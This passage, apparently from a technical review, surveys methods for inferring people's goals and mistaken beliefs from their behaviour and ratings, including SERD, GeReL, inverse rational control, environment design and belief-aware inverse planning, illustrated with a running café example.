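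When the goal is obvious, researchers can instead assume it and infer the beliefs, though few goals outside sport are as easy to write down as winning. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who took winning a game to be worth 1 and losing it 0. They could then infer what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances, although they also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

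### SERD and the expert who is right

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, made an early attempt to do without both assumptions. Their method, SERD, sets out to estimate a person's reward function, the person's belief about what each action does (the internal dynamics model), and what each action really does. The probability of each recorded step is a product of two terms:

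π(a | s; reward, believed dynamics) · P(s′ | s, a)

The policy term π is the chance that a softmax planner with that reward and belief picks action a in state s. The other term is the real chance that the action leads to s′. SERD adjusts all the parameters in small steps to make the whole record as probable as possible.

The formulation allows the expert's belief to be false, but in their experiments Herman and colleagues assumed that the simulated expert knew the true dynamics. They therefore used one set of parameters for both the belief and the reality. The expert had to cross a landscape taken from a satellite image. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, so the expert often did better to go around the trees.

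If the expert's beliefs are tied to reality, the expert's choices also give information about places the expert never goes. For example, someone who takes a long detour around a forest reveals that forest is hard to cross. SERD used this to estimate both the rewards and the dynamics more accurately, and from far fewer demonstrations, than methods that estimated the dynamics from the observed moves alone. It also needed only 45 parameters for the dynamics, because all forest squares shared one set and all open squares another.

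These gains come from the data, but they depend on the expert being right about the dynamics. If the expert had wrongly believed that an easy forest was hard to cross and never entered it, this version of SERD would also have estimated that the forest was hard to cross. Herman and colleagues left comparing the expert's beliefs with the true dynamics to future work. Reddy, Dragan and Levine later compared SERD with their own method, which infers beliefs about dynamics when the reward is known.

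### Rating a robot one has misunderstood

Gong and Zhang tested a method on people with false beliefs. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood and so cleans every room except the living room. A user who doesn't know about the problem may give it a low rating. If the manufacturer takes the rating at face value, it will misjudge what the user wants from a vacuum cleaner.

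Their method, GeReL, takes a set of robot behaviours and a person's rating of each. It assumes that the person imagines the best policy for the robot, given the person's own reward function and beliefs about what the robot's actions do. The predicted rating depends on how closely the robot follows this imagined policy:

rating = highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

The π terms are the softmax probabilities that the person's imagined policy gives to the robot's n actions, and the formula takes their geometric mean. If a robot makes three moves to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.4, and the predicted rating is 2 on a scale with a maximum of 5. Actual ratings are the prediction plus Gaussian noise.

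In GeReL, the reward of a state is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, and the weights have a Gaussian prior. The belief consists of a probability distribution over the next state for each combination of state and action. Each distribution has a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of assigning probabilities to probability distributions. For example, if an action could lead to coffee or juice, a Dirichlet prior could favour beliefs that the two are about equally likely, or beliefs that one of them is nearly certain.

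The exact posterior is too complicated to compute, so Gong and Zhang use variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior. If q is the approximation, w the reward weights and Θ the beliefs, GeReL maximises

E_q[log p(ratings, behaviours, w, Θ) − log q(w, Θ)]

The method draws pairs of reward and belief from the current approximation and computes the ratings each pair would produce. It then shifts the approximation towards pairs that predict the actual ratings well and have reasonable prior probability.

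GeReL's approximation treats reward and belief as independent, so that q(w, Θ) = q(w) · q(Θ). This makes the calculation manageable but represents belief-desire confounding poorly. After Ana's walk, nearly all the probability belongs to the two pairs in which she expects the drink she wants. If wanting and expecting are independent and each is split evenly, all four pairs get 0.25, including the two that her walk has nearly ruled out. Such an approximation scores better by putting almost all its weight on one of the two likely pairs, but it then gives near certainty about which drink Ana wants when the odds should be even. GeReL also fixes the spread of its Gaussian over reward weights in advance, so the ratings can move its estimate of the reward but can't increase the uncertainty around it.

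### Reversed controls

Gong and Zhang first tried GeReL on simulated raters and a 7 by 7 grid, with a prize in one corner and a penalty in another. In one condition, the rater believed that "up" moved the robot down and "down" moved it up. In the other, the rater believed that all four directions were rotated. The table shows how far each method's estimates were from the truth, so smaller numbers are better.

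| Method | Reward error, reversed | Belief error, reversed | Reward error, rotated | Belief error, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| SERD, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |
| GeReL with the true controls assumed | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, assumed that the rater knew the true controls, as did the version of GeReL in the last row. With the controls reversed, both methods inferred the opposite of what the rater wanted. Suppose the rater wants the robot at the top and sees it choose "up". The rater believes this will take the robot down, so gives a low rating. An observer who thinks the rater understands the controls concludes that the rater dislikes the top. The last row is the most useful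 comparison because it differs from the first only in whether the method may revise the belief it attributes to the rater.

Suppose the prize is in the top left corner and the penalty in the bottom left. A rater who wants the prize but wrongly thinks the up and down controls are reversed will usually approve of "down", and so will a well-informed rater who wants to reach the penalty corner. By symmetry, the mistaken rater judges an action on any square exactly as the well-informed rater judges it on the mirror-image square. GeReL could therefore get the direction right only by using differences between the ratings at the top and bottom of the grid, such as how much a wrong move matters close to the corner the rater wants. Using those differences requires a model of how the appeal of a corner fades with distance and how a softmax planner responds to it. GeReL had such a model, and the simulated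 ratings came from the kind of rater it assumes. Real people might differ from the model by more than these two raters differ from each other.

### The coffee robot

Gong and Zhang then tested GeReL on real ratings. In their scenario, a robot fetches coffee for someone in an office. When it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but holding an umbrella makes it more likely to spill the coffee. One group of participants saw a humanoid robot, and another saw a mobile robot that did not look human. Gong and Zhang set the true probabilities so that the humanoid was less likely to spill. They recruited 20 people per group through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 12 in each after removing those who answered too quickly or failed a check.

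Before seeing the robot at work, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale. When asked how much more likely the robot was to spill coffee while using an umbrella, they gave average answers of 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the mobile robot (p = 0.047). When asked how much they cared about the robot getting wet, they averaged 3.67 for the humanoid and 2.83 for the mobile robot (p = 0.027). They then rated seven behaviours. From these ratings alone, GeReL inferred that people expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry, which matched their answers. When the same method assumed that people believed the true probabilities, it wrongly inferred that they cared more about keeping the mobile robot dry.

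That contrast is encouraging because both versions used the same ratings. But GeReL's success was getting the direction of two differences right, which random guessing would do one time in four. The differences are fragile with 12 people in each group, and replacing a few respondents could have eliminated the one about spilling. The study also doesn't identify anyone who held a false belief. Each participant saw only one robot, and a 3 on a five-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular probability of a spill, so the only evidence of error is that the group averages came out in the wrong order.

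The study also shows only that GeReL's estimates agree with people's self-reports, which may not reflect what guided their ratings. The questions themselves may have prompted people to think about spills and rain when they rated the robot. A stronger test would give individual participants a known false belief and check whether GeReL finds it.

GeReL also assumes that raters do not learn from what they watch. On the simulated grid, a rater could see the robot go up after choosing "up" and still believe the controls were reversed. The researchers showed only seven behaviours in the user study, partly to limit such learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds the same assumption of a fixed policy in several other methods that model human error. Interest in raters' beliefs has spread to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgements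 of their output. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists GeReL among its predecessors, along with work by Marklund and Roy that also tries to separate goals from mistaken beliefs about what actions do.

### A forager with the wrong numbers

One setting can reveal more if the person's belief keeps changing within it. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) model an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The animal can travel between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest. It solves this task, a POMDP, almost perfectly, but it assumes wrong values for some of the probabilities. In the test, food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 at each time step, while the simulated animal assumed 0.2.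 Travelling and pressing the button also reduced the animal's reward by amounts that the observer did not know.

The observer sees the lights, the food and the animal's actions, and has to infer the animal's beliefs and costs. Wu and colleagues do this with expectation-maximisation. They start with a guess at the animal's assumptions and costs, and use it to work out what the animal probably believed at each moment. They then use those beliefs to improve the guess, and repeat the two steps.

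This is possible because the animal's beliefs change. When it opens a box, it knows no food is left inside, so its belief that the box holds food drops to zero. The belief then rises at a rate that depends on how quickly the animal thinks food returns. An animal that expects food to return quickly will come back sooner, while one that dislikes pressing the button will wait until food is more likely. These patterns overlap, but the lights and the time since the last visit vary enough that a long record can begin to separate them.

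After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close but not equal to the true values. An error in the estimated cost of pressing the button offset errors in the estimated rates at which the animal thought food came and went. This is a confound of strength, like the one between Ana's confidence and her craving. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal with the estimated values, it chose each action about as often as the first and waited about as long between presses. They take this as a sign of success, but it also shows that the remaining errors have little effect on behaviour.

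They expect more data to reduce the errors, which is plausible because the observer knows the structure of the task and has to estimate only a few numbers. That knowledge is a strong assumption, though. A real animal might wrongly believe that the two boxes are linked, and the method could discover this only if the model included that possibility. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to continuous movements, and again tests it on a simulated agent whose assumptions are known.

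### The closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues wanted to recover the whole range of explanations that fit a path, whereas SERD and inverse rational control search for the single best one. In their example, a man takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a closed noodle shop. He may have set out for noodles without knowing the shop was closed, or he may have been avoiding a donut shop on the shorter route because he knew it would tempt him.

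Their model puts independent uniform priors on the man's utilities, his belief that the noodle shop is open, how strongly he discounts the future and how often he slips, then computes a joint posterior. If he was confident that the shop was open, his path is most probable when he likes noodles a lot. If he thought it was closed, his path gives no evidence about whether he likes noodles. The joint posterior preserves this connection between taste and belief. An observer who averaged over the two cases would lose it and get a moderate estimate of his taste for noodles.

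Forty people wrote explanations of this path. As with the donut shop path, they gave false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations the same way. Temptation ranks low in the model because it accounts for the path only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, and a uniform prior puts most of its weight outside that range. That result depends partly on how wide Evans and colleagues made the prior. If they had confined the utilities to values at which people often feel tempted, temptation would have scored higher.

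Recent work on inverse planning relies on similar choices. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) computes a joint posterior over an agent's goal and beliefs from explicit priors on the goal and on the state of the world. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) scales up the method, but starts each person with a belief that covers every place an object could be. That starting belief is sensible for someone searching an unfamiliar house, but not for Ana, who is already confident about the far café when she sets out.

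### Deciding in advance how accurate people are

Varying the prior shows directly what it contributes. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate a person's reward and internal dynamics model together. They use a setting, λ, to control how accurate they assume that model to be. The prior probability of a model is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the recorded outcomes, raised to the power λ. The prior allows almost any belief when λ is near zero, but requires beliefs to be roughly true when λ is large.

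They tested this on a 5 by 5 grid that an expert crosses from the bottom left corner to the top right. The true reward is all in the top right corner, so a perfect estimate would give that square a weight of 1. With λ at 0.001, which Wei and colleagues say roughly corresponds to SERD, the estimate gave the corner only 0.21 and spread the rest over squares as far as three rows below it. The method also inferred that the expert believed in impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. With λ at 0.5 and 10, the corner received 0.43 and 0.41, and the inferred beliefs included fewer impossible moves. Either a high reward or an over-optimistic belief about where each step leads could explain the expert's steady progress, and without a prior on accuracy, the method used some of both.

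The same prior would settle Ana's case by itself. Suppose the observer also sees ten of the people on the film find juice nine times and coffee once at the far café. This record is 9⁸ times as likely under a belief that gives juice a probability of 0.9 as under one that gives coffee 0.9. Raising that ratio to the power λ gives a factor of 9^(8λ) in favour of the goal hypothesis. The factor is 1.02 when λ is 0.001, 6,561 when λ is 0.5, and a 77-digit number when λ is 10. None of these figures depends on the people's decision to walk on. More data won't make the choice of λ less important, as it usually does with a prior, because this prior gets stronger with every outcome in the record.

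A large λ did well on the grid because the expert knew how the grid worked. If the person were mistaken, a large λ would make their error show up in the inferred reward, much as assuming the true controls reversed the preferences of Gong and Zhang's raters. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of priors for biased people to future work. Until then, an observer can run the inference with several values of λ and should distrust any conclusion about the goal that changes with λ.

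Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state so that they can calculate the others. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the model can match behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. The calculation from the film relied on such a value when it took tea to be worth 4. If tea is worth 6 to these people, the product of probability and utility must be 11 instead of 9, and the model still predicts that 98 in 100 will walk on. The error may appear only when the model is used to predict what people will do in changed circumstances.

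Errors in the observer's model of beliefs have a similar effect. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a bound on the error in an estimated reward. One part of the bound comes from having a limited number of preferences, and another comes from modelling beliefs wrongly. Collecting more preferences reduces the first part, but the second remains unless the model of beliefs improves.

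In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) have the analyst explicitly choose which aspects of a person to fix by assumption, as a standard, and which to learn from behaviour. The result describes the person relative to that standard. Their framework also allows for people who update their beliefs wrongly, which gives the observer another possible explanation for the same action.

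## Watching the same person in different tasks and environments

An observer can better tell whether Ana has an ordinary taste or a craving by seeing her face a different choice, provided the two would lead her to act differently there. Filming more people on the same street doesn't help distinguish a taste from a craving, because everyone faces the same choice.

### Which changes help

Suppose the observer knows that Ana wants coffee, but not whether she has an ordinary taste for it (a utility of 10) and believes she has a 0.9 chance of getting it, or has a craving (a utility of 15) and believes the chance is 0.6. Her expected utility from the coffee is 9 in both cases, so if the walk reduces her utility by c, going is worth 9 − c. If roadworks make the walk longer, she will turn back more often, and when c is 5 she will turn back half the time. This holds in both cases, so the roadworks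 don't help the observer tell them apart.

Suppose the far café phones Ana and promises to keep a coffee for her. Her probability of getting coffee is then 1 under both explanations, so they differ only in the utility of coffee, which is 10 for the ordinary taste and 15 for the craving. If the walk subtracts only 1 from that utility, she would almost certainly go in either case, so the observer also needs a longer walk. If the walk subtracts 8, the ordinary taste makes the trip worth 2, against 4 for tea, and she goes with a probability of about 0.12. The craving makes the trip worth 7, and she goes with a probability of about 0.95. If she goes, the likelihood ratio is about 8 in favour of the craving. If she stops for tea, it is about 19 in favour of the ordinary taste.

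Promising Ana a coffee can also show whether she wants coffee or juice. At a cost of 1, someone who wants coffee goes with a probability of 0.99, and someone who wants juice goes with a probability below 0.01. If Ana goes, she almost certainly wants coffee. The observer can then conclude that she was probably mistaken about the café on her original walk, as long as her taste is the same on both days.

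The other remedy keeps the uncertain event and changes the prize. The observer offers Ana a choice between a gift worth 15 and a ticket for a meal worth 20, which is valid only if the far café has coffee today. If she thinks the café has coffee with probability 0.9, the ticket is worth 18 to her and she takes it with probability 0.95. If she thinks the probability is 0.6, the ticket is worth 12 and she takes it with probability 0.05. The observer has to know what the gift and the meal are worth to her, and assume that the meal is worth the same whether or not the café has coffee.

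Similarly, a negotiator may make a generous offer out of generosity or because they believe the other side would refuse anything less. *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) studies a game in which one player proposes a swap of coloured chips that both players need to reach a goal square. In the paper's model, the proposer values an offer at what it would bring if accepted, multiplied by the probability of acceptance. The paper proves that preferences and beliefs can be told apart if the offers vary enough. The proof relies on some offers being so attractive that the proposer is practically sure of acceptance, which serve the same purpose as Ana's promised coffee. Choices among those offers reveal the proposer's preferences, and choices among riskier ones then reveal the proposer's beliefs.

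Ficici and Pfeffer collected 536 proposals from 69 people. A model that estimated the proposers' beliefs from their offers predicted new proposals slightly better than a model that treated their beliefs as correct, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.07). A model in which proposers assumed that others shared their preferences did much worse. They point out that a proposer who dislikes risk would also make generous offers, and their model did not allow for this.

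### Choosing environments to pin down a reward

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) work out how much an observer can learn about an agent's reward function by choosing the agent's environments. An environment here consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The observer picks an environment, sees what the agent would do in every state, and then picks another. The agent's reward for each state is the same in every environment.

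Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why the reward may remain unknown. Representational unidentifiability arises mostly because adding the same amount to the reward of every state, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, never changes what the agent does. It also arises because a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, and so fits any behaviour. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions predict the same behaviour in the environments tried so far but different behaviour in another. Trying more environments can remove only experimental unidentifiability.

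For example, suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is rewarding too. A second maze can show that the agent also values y. If the agent prefers y in a third maze once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, that shows roughly how much it values x compared with y.

If policy π is optimal in an environment, the reward R must satisfy an inequality for every action a:

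(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a gives them when the agent takes action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the agent's discount factor. The inequality means that following the policy is at least as good as taking action a once and then following the policy. A reward function is consistent with the experiment if it satisfies the inequality for every action. With several experiments, it must be consistent with each one, so adding an environment can only shrink the set of consistent reward functions or leave it unchanged.

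An observer who can build any environment can shrink this set quickly. The observer first finds the best state by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each environment eliminates half the remaining candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α separately for each state, the observer halves the range of possible rewards for all of them with each environment. With 1,000 states, it takes 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 more to place all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The total grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required.

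Real observers have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer that could only put up walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had none. At each step, the observer looked for the maze that would rule out the most reward functions even if the agent behaved in the least informative way. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of many versions of a standard method.

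Rawat and Rust cite a result by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to tell an agent's true reward function from a false one, if the observer knows how each environment works and the two differ sufficiently. In a single environment, an observer can add a bonus for heading towards a place and deduct it on arrival without changing the predicted behaviour. The bonus depends on the chance of getting there. If that chance is different in the second environment, the bonus and the deduction no longer cancel, and the false reward function predicts different behaviour from the true one.

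Amin and Singh's guarantees assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and so knows how each one works. Suppose an observer uses Amin and Singh's gamble to find out what tea is worth to Ana. The observer sets the probability p that a machine dispenses coffee rather than juice, and Ana chooses between the machine and tea. If coffee is worth 10 to her, tea 4 and juice 0, she should prefer the machine once p exceeds 0.4. But if she thinks the machine dispenses coffee half as often as it does, she will switch at 0.8. The observer will then wrongly conclude that tea is worth 8, and testing more values of p will only increase the observer's confidence in that conclusion.

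Confusing the two actions is worse. If Ana mistakes each action for the other in every environment, the procedure infers the opposite of her tastes, as happened with the reversed controls in Gong and Zhang's simulations, and does so as quickly as it would have inferred her real ones.

If Ana misjudges one machine but not another, tea will appear to be worth 8 in one test and 4 in the other. The only reward function that fits both results is one that makes her indifferent to everything. The observer then knows that some assumption is wrong, but not whether Ana misunderstood a machine or changed her mind about tea.

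*CRED* (2026) applies environment design to a robot that asks people for their preferences. In each round the robot chooses an environment, generates two paths through it, asks which one the person prefers, and updates its estimate of the person's reward function. The choice of environment matters because the same path can cross different terrain in different places. But the robot estimates only the reward, so if someone misjudges the terrain, it will probably treat the error as a preference.

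### Learning beliefs where the goal is known

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch a person perform tasks whose goals the researchers know, and estimate what the person thinks each action does. They then use that estimate to work out what the person wants in tasks whose goals the researchers don't know.

For the first step they assume that the person is a softmax planner whose internal dynamics model, T, may be wrong. In task i, which has a known reward R_i, the value the person sees in taking action a in state s is

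Q_i(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R_i(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)]

Here V_i(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, the logarithm of the sum of exp Q_i(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available there. The method, inverse soft Q-learning, adjusts the Q values and T together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty wherever the two sides of the equation differ. Each task has its own Q values, but all tasks share the same T. The method doesn't fit T to what happened after each action, because the person may have expected something else.

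One task with a known goal is not enough to work out a person's beliefs, because any behaviour fits the belief that each move leads straight to the goal. A second task with a different goal can help rule that belief out. Suppose the goal is the top left corner of a grid in one task and the bottom right corner in the other. If the person makes the same move from the same square in both tasks, they can't believe that move leads straight to both corners.

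Watching a person do many tasks may still not be enough to determine their belief. By Rawat and Rust's way of counting, an unrestricted belief about what four moves do on a 7 by 7 grid has 9,604 unknowns, but using each of the 49 squares as the target in turn gives only 7,203 constraints.

Reddy and colleagues therefore add a prior towards the real dynamics. They assume that a person who takes action a expects the real effect of some action, though possibly a different one:

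T(s′ | s, a) = Σ f(a* | s, a) · T_real(s′ | s, a*)

The sum is over the intended actions a*, and f is the probability that the person intends a* when taking a. On the grid, f has only 588 unknown numbers, which four tasks could in principle be enough to determine. The formula rules out beliefs in impossible moves, such as the diagonal ones that Wei and colleagues' method attributed to their expert, but it also can't represent someone who believes there is a gap in a solid wall.

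Reddy and colleagues tested the method on two simulated people using this grid. One had the four direction buttons mixed up in the same way on every square, while the other had them mixed up differently from square to square. The estimates of both people's beliefs improved with more tasks, but the first person's were much easier to learn. The prior helped with the first person and had mixed effects with the second. In another simulation, a person who believed that inertia did not exist steered a sliding object and kept overshooting the target or missing it altogether. The method correctly recovered this belief.

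In the second step, Reddy and colleagues inferred the rewards of simulated people who mixed up the buttons. A standard method failed when it assumed these people knew the controls, but it recovered their rewards accurately when it used the beliefs learned in the first step. A version of SERD that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Only the two-step method used tasks with known goals, so its better results may be due more to that information than to the algorithm.

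### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues also tested the first step on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Nine landing sites provided nine tasks with known goals. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, and the order varied between people.

To estimate what players believed about the game, Reddy and colleagues generated 100 random settings of its physics, including engine power and game speed. They then looked for the mixture of settings under which the players' actions made the most sense. The best explanation was that players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which would also make the forces weaker. This fits the unaided rounds, in which people often crashed as though they had underestimated gravity.

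The computer then used this belief to help the player. For each key press, it calculated where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would bring the spacecraft closest to that point under the real physics. This did not require any information about where the player wanted to land. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

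The improvement shows that the estimated belief was useful, but players may not have held it. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly would also play better if the game were slower, and the help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%. Comparing this help with simply slowing the spacecraft down would have tested this explanation. Alternatively, as Reddy and colleagues suggest, people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. In that case, telling them that gravity is stronger than they think would not help.

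The study also gives little evidence that the method can distinguish one person's beliefs from another's. To help each player, the computer used a belief estimated from earlier players' unaided rounds. When Reddy and colleagues later estimated the belief from each player's own rounds, they got the same result.

### Many goals and one world model

An observer who watches an agent pursue enough known goals can in principle recover everything the agent believes about the effects of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can pursue many goals when instructed to. They describe it as the counterpart of Amin and Singh's result, in which the observer needs many environments to recover one reward function.

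Their method gives the agent a choice between two ways of succeeding and uses that choice to infer which one the agent thinks is more likely. An observer could similarly let Ana choose between winning a prize if the far café has coffee on at least eight of the next ten days and winning the same prize if it has coffee on fewer than eight. If she gives coffee a probability of 0.9 each day, independently of the other days, the first option has a 93% chance of winning by her estimate. If she gives it 0.6, the first option has only a 17% chance, and she should choose the second. Because the prize is the same in both options, how much she wants it doesn't affect which one she should choose.

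Richens and colleagues bound the error in the recovered probability of an outcome by

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can pursue, and δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible chance of success. For an agent that never falls short and an outcome with a probability of 0.9, the error is at most 0.14 when n is 10 and 0.04 when n is 101. If the agent pursues only goals that concern the very next step, its behaviour puts no limits on these probabilities. Choosing one action over another then shows which the agent thinks more likely to succeed, but both could have a high chance or both a low one.

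The main theorem shows that the real dynamics can be recovered from an agent that succeeds at enough long tasks, because such an agent must know how the world works. A variant more relevant here only requires the agent to act nearly optimally according to its own model, and the method recovers that model even if it is wrong. Both versions assume that the agent can see the state of the world and adopts whatever goal the observer gives it. When Richens and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states, it recovered the real dynamics with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. People would be harder to test, since they get tired and may have goals of their own.

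### Do beliefs carry over?

We can infer a person's beliefs from one task and use them in another only if the beliefs are the same in both. This is plausible for Lunar Lander, where moving the flags doesn't change the physics, but it may not be true of Ana.

Suppose a colleague sent Ana out for coffee yesterday, and she valued the drinks as if she wanted coffee herself. She walked past the near café towards the far one. Because the observer knows the goal of the errand, the walk favours the belief that the far café had coffee, rather than juice, by about 55 to 1. Today she takes the same walk for herself. If her belief is unchanged, she probably wants coffee, and the mistake hypothesis gains the full factor of 55 over the goal hypothesis. If there is a one in five chance that she has switched to the opposite belief since yesterday, the factor falls to about 3.7. The errand itself may have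 changed her mind, since she found out what the café had when she got there.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to carry over a person's entire way of planning, including any false beliefs, from one set of tasks to another. They trained a neural network to imitate simulated people in 7,000 grid tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. To score the inferred rewards, they had a perfect planner pursue them and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected. Averaged over all the simulated people, the learned planner scored 89.5%, compared with 79.7% for a network trained to imitate softmax planners and 67.0% for one trained to imitate optimal planners.

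The advantage disappears for the simulated people with false beliefs about probability. The overconfident ones overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result, and the underconfident ones underestimated it.

| Simulated person | Learned planner | Optimal planner assumed | Softmax planner assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, no slips | 82.1% | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| Overconfident, with slips | 79.2% | 7.0% | 84.1% |
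| Underconfident, no slips | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.7% |
| Underconfident, with slips | 91.2% | 86.7% | 91.3% |

In every row, one of the fixed assumptions did at least as well as the learned planner, but which one depended on whether the simulated people made slips. Learning the planner therefore protected against a bad assumption about slips, but learning the false belief added no further benefit. Shah and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the network's imprecise planning. When the simulated people were optimal planners, an exact model scored 98.1% and the learned one 86.9%.

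Each simulated person planned the same way in every task, so the experiment could not test whether real people do. Shah and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that they do, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. An observer can check the assumption by leaving out one of the tasks with a known goal and seeing whether beliefs learned from the others predict what the person does in it. Even if they do, the beliefs may not carry over to a task whose goal is unknown. For example, Ana might look up the café's menu before buying a drink for a colleague but not before buying one for herself.

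## Knowing what the person could see

Evidence from other days and tasks helps only if Ana's beliefs stay the same across them. An observer can avoid that assumption by working out what she could see on the walk in question. Perceptual access is what a person is in a position to perceive, which for sight usually means whatever is in their line of sight. Ana's goal partly determines where she stands, but what she can see from there depends only on walls, distance and light. An observer who knows where she stood can therefore use her perceptual access to narrow down what she believes without first knowing her goal.

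### Ana turns back

Suppose the far café is around a corner, and Ana can't read its menu board until she reaches the door. The board lists juice and no coffee. Once she has read it, she is practically certain that the café has juice, whatever she expected before. She has finished the walk, so going in costs her nothing more. Going back for tea would cost another 1, which makes the tea worth 3. The juice is worth 0 to her on the mistake hypothesis and 10 on the goal hypothesis. With a softmax strength of 1, she turns back with a probability of

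e³ / (e³ + e⁰) ≈ 0.95 on the mistake hypothesis

e³ / (e³ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.001 on the goal hypothesis

If she turns back, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000 in favour of the mistake hypothesis. An observer who started with odds of nine to one for the goal hypothesis, because most people are right about what a café stocks, ends with odds of more than a hundred to one for the mistake hypothesis. If she goes in, the likelihood ratio is about 21 in favour of the goal hypothesis.

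Turning back also shows that Ana expected to find coffee as she walked to the door, since she would hardly have passed the tea otherwise.

The observer has to know both that Ana can read the board and what it lists. If the observer can't see the board, her turning back shows only that it didn't list the drink she wanted, and coffee and juice remain as likely as before. Turning back also doesn't remove the confound of strength, because juice is worth 0 both to someone with an ordinary taste for coffee and to someone with a craving for it.

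### A student and an absent truck

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) built this kind of reasoning into a model and compared the model's judgements with people's. It used the scene from the 2011 model, in which a hungry student passes a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck and turns back.

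For every position the student could occupy, the model computes an isovist, which is the region he could see from there by turning all the way round, with buildings blocking the view. At the start, his isovist contains the Korean truck but not the far parking spot. When he rounds the building, his isovist includes the far spot, and from then on the model treats him as knowing which truck is there.

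For a single action, the model scores each possible explanation as follows:

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) · P(b₁ | o, b₀) · P(o | s) · P(b₀, d, s)

The situation s includes the positions of the trucks and the student, and o is what he sees. His beliefs before and after seeing it are b₀ and b₁, his desires d are a utility for each truck, and a is what he does next. The four factors are easiest to read from right to left:

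- P(b₀, d, s) is the prior over his initial beliefs, his desires and the situation.
- P(o | s) is the probability of what he sees, which depends on the isovist.
- P(b₁ | o, b₀) is his change of belief, which follows Bayes' rule.
- P(a | b₁, d) is the choice of a softmax planner who pays a small cost for every step.

His desires don't appear in the two middle factors, which lead from the situation to his current belief. For a longer path, the model repeats the calculation at every step.

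By walking past the Korean truck, the student shows that he hopes for something better. When he sees the Lebanese truck and leaves it, he shows that he likes the Korean one more. He must therefore have been hoping for the Mexican truck, which is absent, and the walk made sense only if he thought he had a fair chance of finding it. If the far spot is empty, he could have been hoping for either missing truck, and both the model and the people who watched the animations rated the two about equally.

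### How closely the model matched people

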